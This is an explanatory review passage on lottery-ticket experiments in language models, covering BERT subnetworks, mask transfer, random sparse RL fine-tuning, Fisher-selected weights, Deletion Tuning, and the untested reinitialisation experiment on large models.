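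In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) randomly pruned whole components of a BERT with new random weights and trained it on the same kinds of tasks. It scored 63% on MNLI, close to the 61% that Chen and colleagues got from an IMP mask with new weights. The two networks differ in size and in the type of pruning, but the similar scores suggest that losing the pretraining caused most of the drop in accuracy.

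The main experiment compared three kinds of subnetwork from the pretrained model. "Good" subnetworks kept the most important parts, random ones kept a random selection, and "bad" ones kept the parts that pruning had removed, plus enough others to match the good ones in size. All three restarted from the pretrained weights.

When Prasanna and colleagues removed individual weights, the good subnetworks did best and the bad ones worst. When they removed whole attention heads and layers, random selections mostly did as well as good ones. Even the bad ones averaged 0.67 over nine tasks, against 0.52 for the randomly pruned BERT with new weights. The paper's title, "When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning", overstates the result, since full BERT averages about 0.78 in Chen and colleagues' figures. Still, most parts of a pretrained model evidently contain something useful, so the random-mask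 control is essential here.

### Moving BERT masks between tasks

BERT allows a cleaner test of transfer than the image networks, because every task starts from the same pretrained weights. If masks from two source tasks perform differently on a third task, the difference must come from the masks.

Chen and colleagues made a mask with a density of 30% on each of the eleven tasks and tried it on the others. Only three of the eleven masks performed as well as the target task's own mask on more than two other tasks. MNLI's mask transferred to four tasks, SQuAD's to three, MRPC's to one and WNLI's to none. MNLI and SQuAD have many more training examples than MRPC and WNLI, which fits the finding on images that larger datasets produce more general tickets.

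The mask found by repeated pruning on masked language modelling did as well as each target task's own mask, and Chen and colleagues call it *universal*. Removing the smallest pretrained weights in one step gave a mask that matched the target's own in only four cases.

"Universal" suggests more than the comparison shows, because some tasks' own masks fall short of full BERT at 30% density. SQuAD, for instance, needed 60% to pass. When Chen and colleagues tested the language-modelling mask at the density each task needed, it passed on five of the ten other tasks, came within half a point on three more, and fell 1.6 and 2.6 points short on the last two. The mask transfers well, and reusing it could avoid a lot of repeated pruning. But these tasks all build on the same pretraining, so the result doesn't show that the mask could support that pretraining itself.

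### Training a random 1% of the weights

Researchers now often adapt language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, from February 2026, reports that this works even when only a small random subset of the weights is trained.

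The mask has a different role here. A 0 freezes the weight at its pretrained value instead of removing the connection. If $\theta$ stands for the values in training, the usual masked network and this one are

$$f(x;\, m \odot \theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f\big(x;\, m \odot \theta + (1-m) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}\big).$$

Suppose four pretrained weights are (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 1.1) and the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1). A BERT ticket starts from (0.5, 0, 0, 1.1). The newer method starts from all four pretrained values and trains only the first and last, keeping −0.8 and 0.3 fixed. The network therefore still uses all its weights, even at a mask density of 1%.

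The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems and on sorting names into alphabetical order. Nearly all of 20 random masks with a density of 1% did at least as well as training every weight. Performance fell only slightly, if at all, down to a density of 0.05%, but dropped sharply at about 0.01%, which is roughly 49,000 weights in the smaller model.

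The successful masks hardly overlap. Two masks had about 0.5% of their combined positions in common, which is the overlap expected by chance for random masks of this density. The success of so many masks, rather than their low overlap, shows that no particular 1% of the parameters is necessary.

Their explanation is that each training step changes the model's behaviour only slightly, in a small number of directions, and that almost any large enough set of weights can produce those changes. They estimate 44 such directions for the smaller model. The explanation fits the results only loosely. The estimate comes from 150 saved gradients, so it could not have exceeded 150, and the masks stopped working at about a thousand weights per estimated direction.

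The choice of weights may matter more than these results suggest. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, compared random masks with ones chosen by a measure called the *diagonal Fisher*:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ would noticeably change the probabilities of the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues proved that the average gradient for a weight can be at most a constant times $\sqrt{F_i}$, where the constant depends on the training method. Weights with a small $F_i$ therefore have little to learn in any one step.

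On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training the 0.1% of weights with the largest $F_i$ gave 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and training 5% gave 99%. Random masks did substantially worse at every density tested. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement with the February results, since random masks at 1% density needed rates 100 times as high as full training. But Zhang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that any random subset will work.

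Neither set of experiments tests a sparse network. Zeroing the other 99% of the weights would likely be a much harsher change, since BERT loses performance even with random masks that keep far more of its weights.

### Deleting a few weights and training none

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced *Deletion Tuning* in November. The method sets fewer than 0.05% of the weights to zero and leaves the rest at their pretrained values.

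The method applies only to the *gate projection*, a weight matrix in each transformer block that controls how strongly signals pass through the block's hidden units. As in Concrete Ticket Search, it gives each weight $W_{ij}$ a trainable number $G_{ij}$ and multiplies the weight by $\sigma(\alpha\, G_{ij})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

During training, $\alpha$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000, which pushes this factor towards 0 or 1. At the end, the method keeps a weight if $G_{ij}$ is positive and deletes it otherwise. These weights are pretrained, unlike the random weights to which Zhou and colleagues applied their learned masks.

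Lu and colleagues compared the method with training all the weights and with training random subsets of them, using reinforcement learning in each case. The Llama scores are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the Qwen2.5 scores are averages over six mathematics tests. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Random 1% trained | Random 0.05% trained | Deletion Tuning | Share deleted |
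|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 0.035% |
| Llama 3B | 53.5 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 0.042% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 0.046% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 10.4 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 0.041% |
| Qwen 3B | 37.7 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 43.9 | 42.0 | 0.042% |
| Qwen 7B | 40.2 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 0.042% |

Deletion Tuning trailed full training by 1 to 6 points on the smaller models but matched it on the largest model in each family. It also matched full training on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights (55.4% against 54.9%) and on one with 30 billion (58.5% against 58.4%). These leads are too small to mean much. On Llama 8B, for example, the difference is about four of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

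The random subsets did well here too, at most 2 points below full training on any model. This extends the February results to models several times as large.

The improvement came from learning which weights to delete, not from deletion itself. Lu and colleagues also pruned the model without learning a mask, using a standard score that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. With this method, even the best of eight sparsity levels stayed within 2.4 points of the original model.

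Much of Deletion Tuning's gain seems to come from making existing abilities more reliable. The original Llama 8B solved 53.2% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt and 95.3% at least once in 128 attempts. Deletion Tuning raised these figures to 81.8% and 99.6%. The tuned model therefore solved some problems that the original had missed every time, but most of the gain was on problems the original could already sometimes solve.

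The main limitation for the lottery ticket test is that these masks keep more than 99.95% of the network. They show how much a pretrained model can change when it loses a few well-chosen weights, but they aren't evidence that a sparse network can learn.

### What each variant tests

| Variant | Unselected weights | Source of the starting weights | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Zero | The initialisation that led to the mask | The mask and those weights can learn the task together |
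| Random reinitialisation | Zero | A new random draw | The sparse structure can learn from typical untrained weights |
| Ticket on a new dataset | Zero | Early training on the source dataset | The mask and the early weights together suit another task |
| BERT ticket | Zero | Pretraining of the full network | The sparse network can adapt what the full network learned |
| Training a random subset | Stay at pretrained values | Pretraining of the full network | Changing a few weights is enough to adapt the full network |
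| Deletion Tuning | Zero | Pretraining, with no later change | Deleting a few weights is enough to adapt the full network |

### The missing test on a large language model

Only random reinitialisation tests the structure by itself, and as of December 2026 no one seems to have published such a test on a large language model. It would have to repeat all of pretraining with the mask in place. Kuhn and colleagues recently ran reinitialisation tests on a transformer, but they used ViT-tiny, a small image classifier.

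The nearest experiment on a larger language model comes from Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*. They kept the pretrained weights $W_0$ of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, and added a second set of weights $\Delta W$ that started at random:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

The trainable number $\alpha$ starts at one millionth, so the model at first behaves almost exactly as it did after pretraining. Retault and Berreby then applied a version of IMP to $\Delta W$ alone, with $k = 0$.

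The task was to recognise handwritten MNIST digits, given as rows of numbers. SmolLM2's accuracy started near chance and reached 99% with all of the added weights, $\Delta W$, in use. Accuracy fell as pruning continued. By the last round, with 3.5% of the added weights left, the IMP mask was hardly better than a random one. The experiment could not show whether a sparse language model can learn from scratch, because the pretrained weights stayed in place throughout.

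Nobody has run the full test, probably mainly because it would take so much compute. SmolLM2's pretraining covered about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten rounds of IMP at that length, followed by one run from new weights, would take 121 trillion. One-shot pruning would reduce the total to 22 trillion, but each control, whether a random mask or an extra draw of weights, would add another 11 trillion. The BERT experiments leave open whether a sparse language model can learn language without starting from a full model's trained weights, and using a smaller model with a shorter pretraining run would make it practical to find out.
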